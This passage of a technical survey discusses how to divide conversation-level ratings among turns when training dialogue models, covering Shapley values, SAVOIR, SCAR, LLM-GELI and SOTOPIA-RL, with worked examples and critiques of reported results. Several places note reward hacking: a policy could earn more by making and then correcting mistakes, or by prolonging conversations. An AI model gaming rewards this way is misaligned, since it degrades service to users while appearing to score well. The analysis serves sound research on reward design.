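Dividing each conversation's score more accurately among its turns wouldn't remove this bias. Weighting each rating by the inverse of the user's probability of leaving one would remove it, but that probability depends on the user's opinion, which is unknown for users who don't leave ratings.

Clicks, copied text and skipped replies are more plentiful than ratings but have a similar problem. A user who doesn't copy a reply may have disliked it or just not needed a copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address this by sorting training samples into four hidden groups and fitting a reward model that accounts for how likely each reply was to draw feedback.

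Voice assistants can also estimate satisfaction from signs of trouble, such as a user rephrasing a request or interrupting, but these signs are ambiguous. In an example from the 2019 Alexa study, the user asks for music, gets it, and then interrupts with "Stop" to cancel an appointment, so the interruption follows a successful turn.

That study also measured how much some of these signals help. On an application absent from the training data, the estimator's correlation with Response Quality was 0.67. Removing the features for rephrased requests lowered it only to 0.65, while removing a feature that detects phrases such as "sorry, I don't know that one" lowered it to 0.50. That feature relies on a list of phrases, so it fails with an assistant that apologises in other words, which is one reason the 2020 model used sentence embeddings.

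An estimator that relies on rephrasing needs the user's next message, so it can't score a reply the policy has just written. It can still label logged conversations to train a reward model, much as SOTOPIA-RL trains one on whole-dialogue labels.

### Satisfaction with language-model assistants

Recent work on language-model assistants relies more on users' next messages and on automatic judges than on session ratings. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a language model to rate replies in coding conversations from 1 to 5. The researchers then reviewed conversations by hand. If the user's next message contained a complaint about errors, they took it as a sign of dissatisfaction, and if it contained thanks, they took it as a sign of satisfaction. Their reviews agreed with the model's ratings in more than 87% of cases.

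Agreement about satisfaction doesn't guarantee a useful training signal. Liu and colleagues trained models on whether such feedback was positive or negative and on its content, for example that a user wanted clarification. This helped on short, human-written benchmark questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Users may also say thank you only to be polite. In one example from *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), the assistant reports that the requested dates are unavailable, and the user declines an alternative and says thank you. The system treats the thanks as evidence of satisfaction, although the user leaves without a booking.

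Differences between users matter more when a good answer depends on taste. Wang and colleagues collected turn ratings from the users themselves, in Chinese conversations about tasks such as planning trips and choosing gifts. Scores from language-model judges given no information about the user correlated with these ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. Reusing the rating that the same user had given to a similar earlier turn gave a correlation of 0.33. The correlation was 0.36 when a judge was given a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences and its scores were then adjusted to that user's usual range.

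Conversation scores are likely to contain the same differences. A 6 for the booking could mean that a user who usually gives an 8 was disappointed, or that one who usually gives a 5 was pleased. Subtracting each user's average before dividing the score removes this difference in level, but it requires several ratings from each user. It also doesn't capture differences in taste, such as whether the user likes the apology in turn 2 or would have preferred only the correction.

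## Removing turns and dividing credit by Shapley values

One way to measure a turn's contribution is to remove the turn from the conversation and see how the score changes. The user can't rate the altered conversation, so a judge has to, usually a language model or a reward model. The contribution is then the difference between the judge's scores with and without the turn.

### Leave-one-out contributions

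Let $N$ be the set of all turns in a conversation, and let $v(K)$ be the judge's score when only the turns in $K$ keep their original replies. A neutral reply such as "Let me look into that" replaces the others. Suppose the judge scores the versions of the booking as follows:

| Original replies kept | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 1 (wrong city) | 2 |
| 2 (apology and correction) | 4 |
| 3 (confirmation) | 7 |
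| 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| All | 6 |

The worst version keeps turns 1 and 3, because the assistant then confirms a booking in the wrong city.

The *leave-one-out contribution* of turn $i$ is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, the drop in the score when a neutral reply replaces that turn and everything else stays the same. It is −1 for the slip, +5 for the correction and +3 for the confirmation. The correction was worth only +4 when we compared it with a repeated mistake earlier, but there the rest of the conversation could change. Here, turn 3 always confirms the booking, even if nobody has corrected the city.

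These contributions add up to 7, although the booking conversation scores only 2 points more than one made of neutral replies. The slip seems to do little harm because the conversation also contains its correction, and the correction seems valuable because the conversation contains the slip. Their contributions sum to +4, yet removing both would raise the score from 6 to 7. A policy trained on these contributions could increase its reward by making mistakes so that it can correct them.

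Redundant turns have the opposite problem. If the assistant confirms the booking twice, removing either confirmation changes nothing, so neither gets any credit.

### Averaging over all orders

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, deals with both problems by measuring each turn in many different contexts. Start with neutral replies throughout and restore the original replies one at a time. A turn's contribution is the change in the score when its reply returns. The booking's three replies can return in six orders:

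| Order of return | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −2 | +1 | +3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −2 | +5 | −1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | −6 | +5 | +3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−2.17** | **+1.83** | **+2.33** |

For a conversation of $n$ turns, the average is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(K \cup \{i\}) - v(K)\big].$$

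The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the turns in $K$ return before turn $i$. No other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which is 2 for the booking.
- *Symmetry*: two turns that always contribute equally get the same value, so two identical confirmations share the credit.
- *Null player*: a turn that never changes the score gets zero.
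- *Additivity*: if the score is the sum of two ratings, say for accuracy and politeness, the values for the two ratings add up to the values for the score.

The slip and the correction now get a combined credit of −0.33. The sign is right, but the size is only a third of the one point they took off the conversation's score.

### Estimating the values by regression

Game theorists call a set such as $K$ a *coalition*. Leave-one-out contributions need $n+1$ scores from the judge, while exact Shapley values need a score for each of the $2^n$ coalitions, which is over a million for 20 turns. KernelSHAP, a common shortcut, scores a sample of coalitions and fits a model in which each turn adds a fixed amount:

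$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{K} w_K \Big(v(K) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in K} \phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad w_K = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|K|}\,|K|\,(n-|K|)}.$$

The fit must also satisfy $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. If the sum runs over all other coalitions, the solution equals the exact Shapley values.

We can check this by hand for the booking, where all six weights are ⅓. Restoring only the correction adds 0 points, and removing only the correction lowers the score by 5, so the average is 2.5. The same average is −1.5 for the slip and 3 for the confirmation. The three averages add up to 4 instead of 2, so the regression subtracts ⅔ from each, which gives −2.17 for the slip, 1.83 for the correction and 2.33 for the confirmation.

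In longer conversations, the weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 16 turns, a coalition of one turn has about 3,400 times the weight of a coalition of eight. A limited sample should therefore consist mainly of coalitions that keep or drop only a few turns.

### How SAVOIR computes turn rewards

Feng and colleagues use this method in SAVOIR to train language models for social conversations. They start from dialogues in which GPT-4o plays both people in a scenario, each with a private goal. SAVOIR then processes each dialogue in four steps:

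1. It samples coalitions of one speaker's utterances. The sample always includes the empty and the full coalition, each utterance alone and each set with one utterance missing.
2. For each coalition, it builds a history from those utterances and the partner's replies to them, and deletes the rest.
3. It simulates two continuations to the end of the dialogue and averages their scores. Reaching the goal counts for 50% of the score, the relationship for 30% and gaining knowledge for 20%.
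4. It estimates the Shapley values by regression and rescales them to between 0 and 10.

A reward model learns to predict the rescaled values from the history and the utterance, and GRPO trains a 7-billion-parameter policy on its predictions.

In an example from Feng and colleagues, Mia wants to finish a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. In four utterances, Mia says that she needs to win, offers to help afterwards, refines the offer to five more minutes and a detailed outline, and closes the deal. The dialogue's value is 5.0 with none of her utterances, 7.5 with only the refined offer, 6.8 with everything except the refined offer, and 8.0 with all four. The refined offer therefore adds 2.5 points if it is restored first and 1.2 if it is restored last. Its Shapley value is 1.5, and the other three utterances get 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, in order. The total is 3.0, the difference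 between this dialogue's value of 8.0 and the simulated estimate of 5.0 for a new dialogue.

The simulated continuations also let the speaker make up for a deleted utterance. If the confirmation in turn 3 were deleted, the booking assistant would probably confirm in the continuation, so the original confirmation would get little credit. This is reasonable for training, because the policy needs no extra reward for what it would do anyway.

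Sampling makes the computation feasible. For 16 utterances, the stated formula gives 194 coalitions instead of 65,536, although Feng and colleagues use 98 when calculating how much computation is needed. They estimate that labelling the dialogues and training the reward model takes about 20 hours on two GPUs.

However, SAVOIR runs only two simulations per coalition, so its Shapley values are noisy. If the scores of simulated dialogues have a standard deviation of 1 point, each Shapley value in a four-utterance dialogue has a standard error of about 0.4, even if SAVOIR evaluates all 16 coalitions. Mia's opening statement has a value of 0.4 and her closing line 0.3, so their order could easily reverse in another run. The reward model averages out some of this noise because it learns from many dialogues.

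### Rescaling within a conversation

The rescaling in the last step is

$$\hat\phi_i = 10 \cdot \frac{\phi_i - \min_j \phi_j}{\max_j \phi_j - \min_j \phi_j}.$$

Rescaling turns Mia's values into 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0, which violates efficiency because they add up to 15 instead of 3. For the booking, the rewards become 0, 8.9 and 10. A turn that contributed nothing to the booking would get 4.8 instead of 0, which violates the null-player axiom.

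Rescaling also removes the conversation's overall level, so the worst turn of an excellent conversation gets 0 and the best turn of a terrible one gets 10. Suppose a clean booking scores 7, with +2 for naming the right city and +1 for the confirmation. After rescaling, this confirmation gets 0, while the confirmation in the booking with the slip gets 10. If all turns contribute almost equally, the formula stretches the noise that separates them over the full scale.

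GRPO compares replies to the same history, which removes some of these distortions, but a worse reply can still score higher than a better one. For example, one reply might contribute +3 in a dialogue whose contributions range from +1 to +6, while another reply to the same history contributes +1 in a dialogue where they range from −1 to +1. After rescaling by each dialogue's minimum and maximum, the better reply gets 4 and the worse one gets 10. Yu and colleagues also rescale by the minimum and maximum in SOTOPIA-RL, so the two methods may share this weakness.

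### Does SAVOIR train a better policy?

SAVOIR's lead over SOTOPIA-RL depends on whose SOTOPIA-RL results we use, and not only on hard scenarios with GPT-4o. The original SOTOPIA-RL paper reports higher scores for its method in two of the four settings that Feng and colleagues tested:

| Scenarios and partner | SAVOIR | SOTOPIA-RL in Feng and colleagues | SOTOPIA-RL in Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
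| Hard, GPT-4o | 7.18 | 6.68 | 7.17 and 7.39 |
| Hard, similar model | 7.93 | 7.81 | 7.81 and 7.75 |
| All, GPT-4o | 8.42 | 8.31 | 8.31 |
| All, similar model | 8.43 | 7.80 | 8.57 |

SAVOIR uses a copy of the policy as the similar model, while Yu and colleagues use the policy from before reinforcement learning. Where the table has two numbers, they report two results for the same pairing.

Feng and colleagues say they reran SOTOPIA-RL with the same computing resources, which would make the comparison fairer. Yet all their SOTOPIA-RL scores except the 6.68 also appear in Yu and colleagues' paper. That paper lists the 7.80 as the score of the model before reinforcement learning, so it was probably taken from the wrong row. With Yu and colleagues' numbers, SAVOIR leads by less than 0.2 at best and trails by 0.14 on the full set with a similar model. The two SOTOPIA-RL results for hard scenarios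 with GPT-4o differ by 0.22, which is more than any of these leads. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the partner, SAVOIR led SOTOPIA-RL by 0.10. Human annotators preferred SAVOIR's turn rewards, but its advantage in policy training is unproven.

Feng and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately, on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o. One variant used only expected values, rewarding each utterance with $v(\{i\})$, its simulated value when all the others are missing. It scored 6.89, and a "Shapley-only" variant scored 6.96. The full method scored 7.18, but a modest change in settings, giving the three parts of the score equal weight, lowered its result to 6.98. That drop is about as large as the full method's lead over the two variants.

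The paper doesn't make clear what the Shapley-only variant computed. According to the paper, the variant replaces the simulations with the final outcome of the complete dialogue. If every coalition has that same value, adding an utterance never changes the value, so all the Shapley values are zero and the rescaling divides zero by zero. If the empty coalition is instead set to zero, each of the $n$ utterances gets the same share, $1/n$ of the outcome. The variant must have done something else, perhaps scoring the shortened transcripts directly, but Feng and colleagues don't explain it. Its result of 6.96 is therefore poor evidence that Shapley values help without simulations. The increase from 6.89 to 7.18 is a clearer test of their benefit, but that test leaves out leave-one-out contributions with the same simulations, an alternative that needs less computation.

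### Smaller units and groups of turns

In SCAR, Cao and colleagues divide the score of a single response among its tokens, phrases or sentences. They need no simulations, because $v(K)$ is a reward model's score for the response with the missing parts left blank. They set $v(\emptyset)$ to zero so the credits add up to the full score. In the booking example, this would add 1.33 to each turn's value, giving −0.83, 3.17 and 3.67, which sum to 6.

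The credits can be negative, unlike attention weights. In a sentence about a film that was disturbing to sit through but ultimately powerful and moving, "moving" got +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, while several words in the critical part had negative credit. Training on these credits also led to higher rewards than an even split or a single reward at the end:

| Task | SCAR | Even split | Reward at the end only |
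|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 9.27 | 7.73 | 6.86 |
| Summaries | 4.35 | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| Following instructions | 7.31 | 6.17 | 6.93 |

These results are averages over five runs, and they are stronger evidence than SAVOIR's because they include a comparison with an even split. The rewards come from the same reward models that were used to assign the credit, but language-model judges also preferred SCAR's output to that of attention-based credit in 60.3% of comparisons for summaries and 54.9% for instructions.

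Larger units save a lot of computation. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, and the rewards were similar in one run of each. SCAR also replaces Shapley values with *Owen values*, which use a grouping of the units. To calculate one unit's credit, SCAR includes or excludes each of the other groups as a whole. According to Cao and colleagues, this makes the number of evaluations grow with the square of the number of units instead of exponentially.

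Grouping has another advantage for conversations. Suppose we put the slip and its correction in one group and the confirmation in another. The confirmation can now return only before or after the whole pair, and it adds 3 points either way. The Owen values are −2.5 for the slip, +1.5 for the correction and +3 for the confirmation. They still add up to 2, but the values for the slip and the correction now sum to −1, which matches the 1 point the booking would gain without them. However, the developer has to know which turns belong together.

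### Scores for conversations that nobody would have

Deleting utterances often leaves a history that makes no sense. If only Mia's last utterance remains, the dialogue opens with "Great, let's get started then", although nobody has proposed anything. SAVOIR always includes such one-utterance histories, and the regression gives them high weights. Replacing a deleted utterance with a neutral reply helps only partly, because later turns still refer to the original.

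The judge may score these texts unreliably because it learned from ordinary ones. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) makes this criticism of methods that score unfinished responses, and presents SCAR as a solution. But SCAR scores responses with phrases blanked out, which are also unlike the reward model's training data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR assumes the reward model can score partial text meaningfully. They write that the policy would ideally fill the gaps with new text, but they use blanks for practical reasons.

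One wrong score can change the sign of a turn's credit. Suppose that deleting turn 2 of the booking also deletes the user's complaint. Suppose the judge then overlooks the wrong city and gives turns 1 and 3 together a score of 7 instead of 1. The Shapley values become −1.17, −0.17 and +3.33, so the correction in turn 2 now counts as harmful. All four axioms still hold, because they ensure only that $v$ is divided fairly, whether or not it measures what the user cared about.

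### Turns happen in order

Even with a perfect judge, averaging over all orders can reward the wrong reply. Suppose the assistant could end the booking with a longer confirmation that repeats the apology and the right city. This is redundant after turn 2, so the conversation scores 5.5 instead of 6. But if turn 2 were missing, the longer confirmation would repair the slip and raise the score for turns 1 and 3 from 1 to 6. With the other scores unchanged, its Shapley value is

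$$\frac{7-4}{3} + \frac{6-2}{6} + \frac{7-4}{6} + \frac{5.5-3}{3} = 3.0,$$

compared with 2.33 for the better, shorter confirmation. The longer one earns credit for helping in a conversation that didn't take place. Both one-turn and whole-conversation training would favour it, because turn 3 is the last turn and its own reward is all that counts.

Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged, because every complete response keeps its total reward. As with attention-based credit, keeping the total reward the same doesn't ensure that individual choices get the correct credit.

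The policy writes turn 3 after turns 1 and 2, so the most relevant order for training is the one in which the turns happened. This order is in the first row of the table of orders, and its contributions are −2, +1 and +3. They add up to 2, give the slip and its correction a combined total of exactly −1, and can be calculated from only four of the eight scores. Each contribution is the change in the score when that turn is added to the conversation, much like RUDDER's changes in the predicted score. The contributions violate symmetry, because the first of two identical confirmations gets all the credit, but this is an advantage for training, since the second confirmation added nothing.

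### Replacing a turn and letting the conversation continue

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* avoids incoherent histories by replacing actions instead of deleting them. Li and colleagues let a baseline policy choose the replacement, then simulate what follows. While the simulation stays in the same states as the original episode, it reuses the original actions and chance events so that luck cancels out of the comparison. In one of their tasks, the agent must make up to 25 correct choices in a row, while each step offers a smaller immediate reward for stopping. A version that also replays important episodes was the only one to scale beyond 10 steps, though its performance declined on the longest chains. Random replacements almost always break these chains, so most simulations earn no reward.

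In a conversation, a changed reply leads to a history that will never match the original again, so the policy has to write all later replies anew. If the baseline is the policy itself, only the first replaced turn matters, and the expected score of the simulation is the forecast just before that turn's reply. The Shapley calculation then divides each change in forecast equally among the turn where it happened and all the turns before it. The booking's changes in forecast were −1.3, +0.2 and +0.5. If the user's messages contain no news of their own, the Shapley values are

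$$\phi_1 = -1.3 + \frac{0.2}{2} + \frac{0.5}{3} = -1.03, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{0.2}{2} + \frac{0.5}{3} = 0.27, \qquad \phi_3 = \frac{0.5}{3} = 0.17.$$

The total is still −0.6, but two thirds of the confirmation's credit goes to earlier turns, including the slip. In a conversation of 20 turns, the last reply would get credit for only a twentieth of its own effect. The plain changes in forecast take less computation and credit each turn with its whole effect.

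## Asking a language model to divide the score

To estimate Shapley values, a judge has to score many altered versions of every conversation. It takes less computation to show a language model the original transcript once and ask how much each turn contributed.

First, a large language model reads the finished conversation, sometimes along with its score, and assigns a number to every turn. A smaller reward model then learns to predict these numbers from the history and the reply alone, because during policy training it has to score each reply before the conversation continues. In the booking example, the language model might assign −2 to the wrong city, +3 to the correction and +5 to the confirmation, which add up to the user's score of 6.

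### What the reward model can't learn

A reward model trained this way learns the average label $\ell$ for each history $h$ and reply $a$. The variation in the labels has two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid h,a]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid h,a)\big],$$

and the reward model loses the second, which comes from later events.

This loss is sometimes useful because it averages out luck, such as the kitchen fire after a good recommendation. But the average is only right if conversations continue the way the training conversations did. In SOTOPIA-RL, GPT-4o played both characters in those conversations, so an opening that works only with GPT-4o's skilful follow-up gets a high reward even if the smaller policy can't follow it up. The reward model also needs many similar histories to average over, and its rewards don't show why one particular user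 gave a 6. A developer who wants to know that should read the original labels.

### Parts that must add up

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* applies the procedure to the half-hour video conversations in CANDOR. Its method, LLM-GELI, gives OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and one participant's rating of how positive they felt, and prompts it to distribute that rating over the other participant's utterances. The values can be positive, negative or zero and must add up to the rating, but only the prompt enforces this, so o3-mini's values can have a different sum.

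Most rewards are positive because they must sum to the conversation's rating, and only about 2% of ratings are below 50 on the 100-point scale. Even if a conversation left the participant indifferent and was rated perhaps 50, the language model must divide 50 points among its turns.

A second variant adds the listener's reactions. Software measures 16 features of the listener's voice and face, such as pitch, gaze, nodding, smiling and signs of eight emotions. The features are averaged over each utterance and added to the transcript as short text descriptions. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. The text-only variant gives this question a neutral or slightly positive reward because it shows interest, while the variant with reactions gives it a negative one. The paper suggests that the listener looked or sounded uncomfortable. In both variants, the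 final reward model takes only text as input, so it can learn to penalise such questions only if their wording and the earlier conversation indicate that they are unwelcome.

The researchers then trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each set of rewards. Crowdworkers read a dialogue history with replies from all the systems and marked every reply that met a criterion. The dialogues came from CANDOR, SODA (social dialogues written by GPT-3.5), and ESConv (emotional support conversations between people). The table shows the percentage of replies that made the crowdworkers want to talk to the system again. The last column instead shows the percentage of ESConv replies that made sense.

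| Policy | CANDOR | SODA | ESConv | Made sense (ESConv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 16.3 | 5.3 | 17.1 | 92.0 |
| Trained with RRD | 2.3 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 62.0 |
| Trained with GELI | 23.3 | 6.3 | 31.1 | 92.0 |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 20.0 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 83.0 |
| LLM-GELI with listener's reactions | 21.3 | 6.3 | 39.9 | 77.0 |

The most informative comparison is between RRD and the text-only variant, since both learned only from transcripts and ratings. The text-only variant, which uses the language model's division of the score, did much better on CANDOR and ESConv. GELI fits the ratings and also learns from facial expressions. LLM-GELI clearly beats it only on ESConv, where LLM-GELI's replies made sense less often. Each reward model and each policy was trained only once, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

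These ratings may also be a poor measure of whole conversations. On CANDOR, raters chose to continue after the real participants' replies only 8% of the time, half as often as after the untrained Llama 2's. Many of the participants' replies were just "Mhm" or "Yeah", which look dull in isolation. Yet participants rated conversations full of such replies about 78 out of 100 on average.

### What a fit error of 24 shows

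LLM-GELI's mean squared error on the conversation ratings is 25.0 for the text-only variant and 24.3 for the variant with the listener's reactions. RRD, the best of the fitted decompositions, has an error of 172, and always predicting the mean gives 245. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* presents LLM-GELI's lower error as evidence that its decomposition is more accurate.

However, o3-mini knew each rating before dividing it. Splitting a known total equally, as in 2, 2 and 2 for the booking, gives zero error but does not show which turns mattered. If the reported error describes o3-mini's own numbers, it measures only how far their sum was from the rating, typically about 5 points.

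The paper's formula defines the error for the smaller reward model, which doesn't see the rating, but the discussion credits the language model's redistribution. The paper also doesn't specify which conversations it used to measure the error. If it used the 360 training conversations, the reward model may have memorised labels that already contained the ratings. If it used the 40 test conversations, an error of 24 would mean that the transcript alone explains 90% of the variance in people's ratings, compared with 30% for RRD. This seems implausible after training on so few conversations, especially as people's feelings also depend on things the transcript leaves out.

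The affect gap also casts doubt on the accuracy of the division. This gap is the difference in average reward between turns that met a positive facial expression and other turns. It is −0.001 for the text-only variant and 0.012 for the variant with reactions, compared with 0.063 for GELI. A conversation has roughly 80 utterances per speaker, which makes the average reward about one point, so a gap of 0.012 is tiny. o3-mini had descriptions of the expressions in the second variant, so either it made little use of them or the smaller model couldn't predict their effect from text. The affect gap of o3-mini's own labels would show which, but the paper doesn't report it.

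The paper also warns that small changes to the prompt can change the rewards considerably. A developer could at least run several versions of the prompt and discard labels that differ widely between them.

### The score times an importance

SOTOPIA-RL drops the requirement that the parts add up. After each simulated conversation, a language model grades from 0 to 10 how well a character reached its private goal. GPT-4o then rates the importance of each of that character's utterances, in most cases from 0 for no effect to 3 for a decisive one. With $A_t$ for the importance rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $G$ for the goal score, the reward is

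$$r_t = G \cdot A_t.$$

If the booking's turns have importances of 0, 2 and 3, their rewards are 0, 4 and 6. The prompt that Yu and colleagues published has no place for the score, which is used only in the multiplication. GPT-4o therefore has to infer the outcome from the transcript, unlike o3-mini in LLM-GELI.

Yu and colleagues compared this rule with three others. The policies started from a model trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, and that model was also their partner in the test.

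| Rule | Rewards for the booking | Goal score, hard scenarios | Goal score, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 6.76 | 7.80 |
| Uniform | 6, 6, 6 or 2, 2, 2 | 5.61 | 6.76 |
| One turn only | 0, 0, 6 | 6.64 | 7.72 |
| Shares that sum to the score | 0, 2.4, 3.6 | 6.74 | 7.97 |
| Free attribution | 0, 4, 6 | 7.21 | 8.11 |

Two of the baselines also have weaknesses. The main text defines the uniform reward as the full score for every turn, while the appendix divides the score by the number of turns. The second version would favour replies that end a conversation quickly, which might explain why uniform rewards made the policy worse. The other baseline rewards only the most critical utterance, "whether it is bad or good impact", so in the booking it could select the turn with the wrong city and give it all 6 points.

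### Why dropping the sum helped

According to their appendix, Yu and colleagues calculated the shares by dividing GPT-4o's free attributions by their sum. GPT-4o therefore had the same freedom in both cases, so the division must explain why free attribution did better. The paper instead credits the greater freedom that free attribution gives the language model.

For example, suppose a clean booking scores 7, and naming the right city and confirming the booking both have an importance of 3. Each gets a share of 3.5. Now suppose the user asks four more questions, the assistant answers them equally well, and the score is still 7. Each of the six turns then gets 1.17. The first reply loses two thirds of its reward because of good replies that came later, while free attribution gives it 7 in both conversations. The reward model's input doesn't show how many good replies will follow, so the shares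 add noise to its labels. They may also train it to give lower rewards to replies that keep a conversation going.

This advantage depends on one-turn training, which SOTOPIA-RL uses. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that multiplying a final reward by coefficients that don't sum to one changes which policy is optimal. With whole-conversation training, free attribution would give the two-turn booking 14 points and the six-turn version 42, so a policy could earn more by prolonging the conversation.

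Free attribution's lead is also less secure than the table suggests. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues left the policy unchanged and used each reward model to choose the best of several sampled replies. The reward model trained on shares did better, with a goal score of 7.20 on the hard scenarios against 6.97 for free attribution. Shares may be good enough for ranking replies, even if they are worse for training the policy.

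When GPT-4o rated how much each utterance contributed to the characters' relationship instead of to the goal, the resulting policy reached a goal score of 7.24, as high as with goal labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from rewarding friendly, engaged replies in general, so a higher goal score doesn't prove that GPT-4o identified the utterances that achieved the goal.

### Does the score survive the rescaling?

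The full version of SOTOPIA-RL combines labels for the goal, the relationship and the knowledge a character gained, and it scored 7.81 on the hard scenarios. Before averaging the three, it rescales each by its minimum and maximum. The paper doesn't define the set of turns over which it takes these. Its formula most naturally means the turns of one conversation, and in that case any positive score cancels:

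$$\frac{G A_t - \min_k G A_k}{\max_k G A_k - \min_k G A_k} = \frac{A_t - \min_k A_k}{\max_k A_k - \min_k A_k}.$$

The booking's rewards would be 0, 0.67 and 1 whether the user gave it a 6 or a 2. The conversation score would not affect the size of the rewards, and the best policy would have learned almost entirely from GPT-4o's assessment of the transcript. If the minimum and maximum come from the whole dataset instead, the score still affects the rewards.

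Even if the score cancels, information about the outcome can still reach the labels, because GPT-4o reads the whole conversation and is prompted to give less credit to an utterance when the other character responds badly. This is probably why labels made with hindsight trained a much better policy than labels based on the history alone (7.81 versus 6.69). Labels based on the history contain only GPT-4o's predictions about what will work. Hindsight adds the other character's actual reactions, which the reward model can average over many conversations.

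A later test gives only weak support for SOTOPIA-RL's improvement. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested SOTOPIA-RL with four different partners and compared it with a policy that only imitates good conversations. On 259 test scenarios, SOTOPIA-RL reached its goals 48.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.4% for the imitation policy. With Qwen3.5-35B as the partner, the imitation policy did slightly better, 49.9% to 49.0%.

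### Can a language model supply what the score lacks?

Conversation scores alone can't determine turn rewards, so a language model that divides a score must rely on knowledge from elsewhere. The argument for using one is that it has a lot of relevant knowledge. In the log where a correction followed every slip, regression couldn't distinguish weights of −3 and +2 from weights of 0 and −1. A language model can identify the wrong city as a mistake and the correction as helpful without a conversation in which the slip went uncorrected. It can also use a message such as "No, I said Lyon" to identify the reply that caused the problem.

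Yu and colleagues add that GPT-4o and weaker language models largely agree, with rank correlations above 0.7 between their labels. Human labels also correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's. The trained 7-billion-parameter policy scored higher than GPT-4o on the hard scenarios (7.17 to 6.97) with GPT-4o as the partner, so it had learned to do more than imitate the model that labelled its data.

But agreement between models shows only that their labels have something in common. Suppose each model's label is the sum of a part common to all the models and an independent error. If two models' labels correlate at 0.7, the common part accounts for 70% of the variance. If that part is the turn's true contribution, each model's labels correlate with the truth at $\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 0.84. But the models would agree just as much if the common part were a bias unrelated to the truth, and then their labels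 would have zero correlation with the truth.

The models probably share habits because they learn from similar text, and here they also followed the same prompt. Its rules are to avoid giving the top rating to more than one utterance, and to give no more than 1 once the goal has been reached. Models that follow these rules will agree on many labels even if they misjudge what changed the other character's mind. Feng and colleagues object more generally that dividing the score this way is a heuristic with no guarantee of accuracy. *HISR* (2026), a paper on training agents for tasks with many steps, describes turn labels from GPT-4 as noisy, and single turns as too small a unit when a sub-goal takes several turns.

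Showing the model the score creates another problem. A model given a score of 3 will look for a bad turn to explain it, even if the user was just in a bad mood. A developer could test for this by giving the model the same transcript twice, once with a score of 3 and once with a score of 9. Some change in the model's ratings is reasonable, since a low score is evidence that something went wrong. But if the model rates a harmless reply as helpful when the score is 9 and harmful when it is 3, it is inventing a reason for the score.

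SOTOPIA-RL is a favourable case because GPT-4o both grades the conversations and labels the turns, so it only has to apply its own standards consistently, not infer another person's. LLM-GELI uses a language model to explain strangers' feelings, which is harder, and its evidence that the turn rewards are faithful is much weaker. It therefore seems reasonable to trust a language model to find a wrong city, but not to work out why one participant enjoyed a conversation more than another.

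A consistent grader can still be wrong about the outcome. Kang and colleagues had 13 language models coordinate everyday plans and checked whether each plan worked and whether the conversation supported it. Of the conversations that a language model rated at least 8 out of 10 for goal completion, 36% failed this check. GPT-5.6 Luna had a higher average goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but passed the check on 52% of tasks, compared with 82.5% for Gemini. Even a perfect division of such ratings would reward a turn that confirms an unworkable plan.

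### Scoring turns without dividing anything

Several methods from 2026 use a language model to judge each turn directly, so they don't need to divide a final score. In Wang and colleagues' method, the judge writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal and sensitivity to the other person. A reply's score on each quality is the share of criteria it meets. The weights on the qualities shift during the conversation from building rapport to pursuing the goal and then to ending well. Each turn's reward is 0.3 times the weighted average of its scores, and the last turn also receives the reward for the outcome.

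In the test with four partners, a policy trained this way reached its goals 52.3% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for SOTOPIA-RL with the same base model. The method also trains on whole conversations, so its turn rewards may not explain the difference.

Training on whole conversations brings back the problem of extra turns. Suppose the three replies in the booking with the slip have weighted averages of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, and both replies in the clean booking have 0.9. The turn rewards add up to 0.63 for the booking with the slip and 0.54 for the clean one. If the outcome reward is the user's score divided by ten, the totals are 1.23 and 1.24, so making and correcting a mistake is rewarded almost as much as avoiding it.

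*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* reduces this problem by rewarding progress. A judge scores goal completion from 0 to 10 before and after each reply. The method divides a gain by the distance from the earlier score to 10, or a loss by the distance from the earlier score to 0. It then maps the result to a reward between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no change. If the booking's score starts at 5 and then moves to 3, 5 and 6, the three replies receive rewards of 0.30, 0.64 and 0.60.

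The judge's scores can vary even for nearly identical dialogues, so the method samples several replies to each history and measures the variance of their scores. If the variance is below a threshold, the method rewards the replies for following a planned strategy instead. This prevents training on very small score differences, but a noisy judge can also produce large ones.

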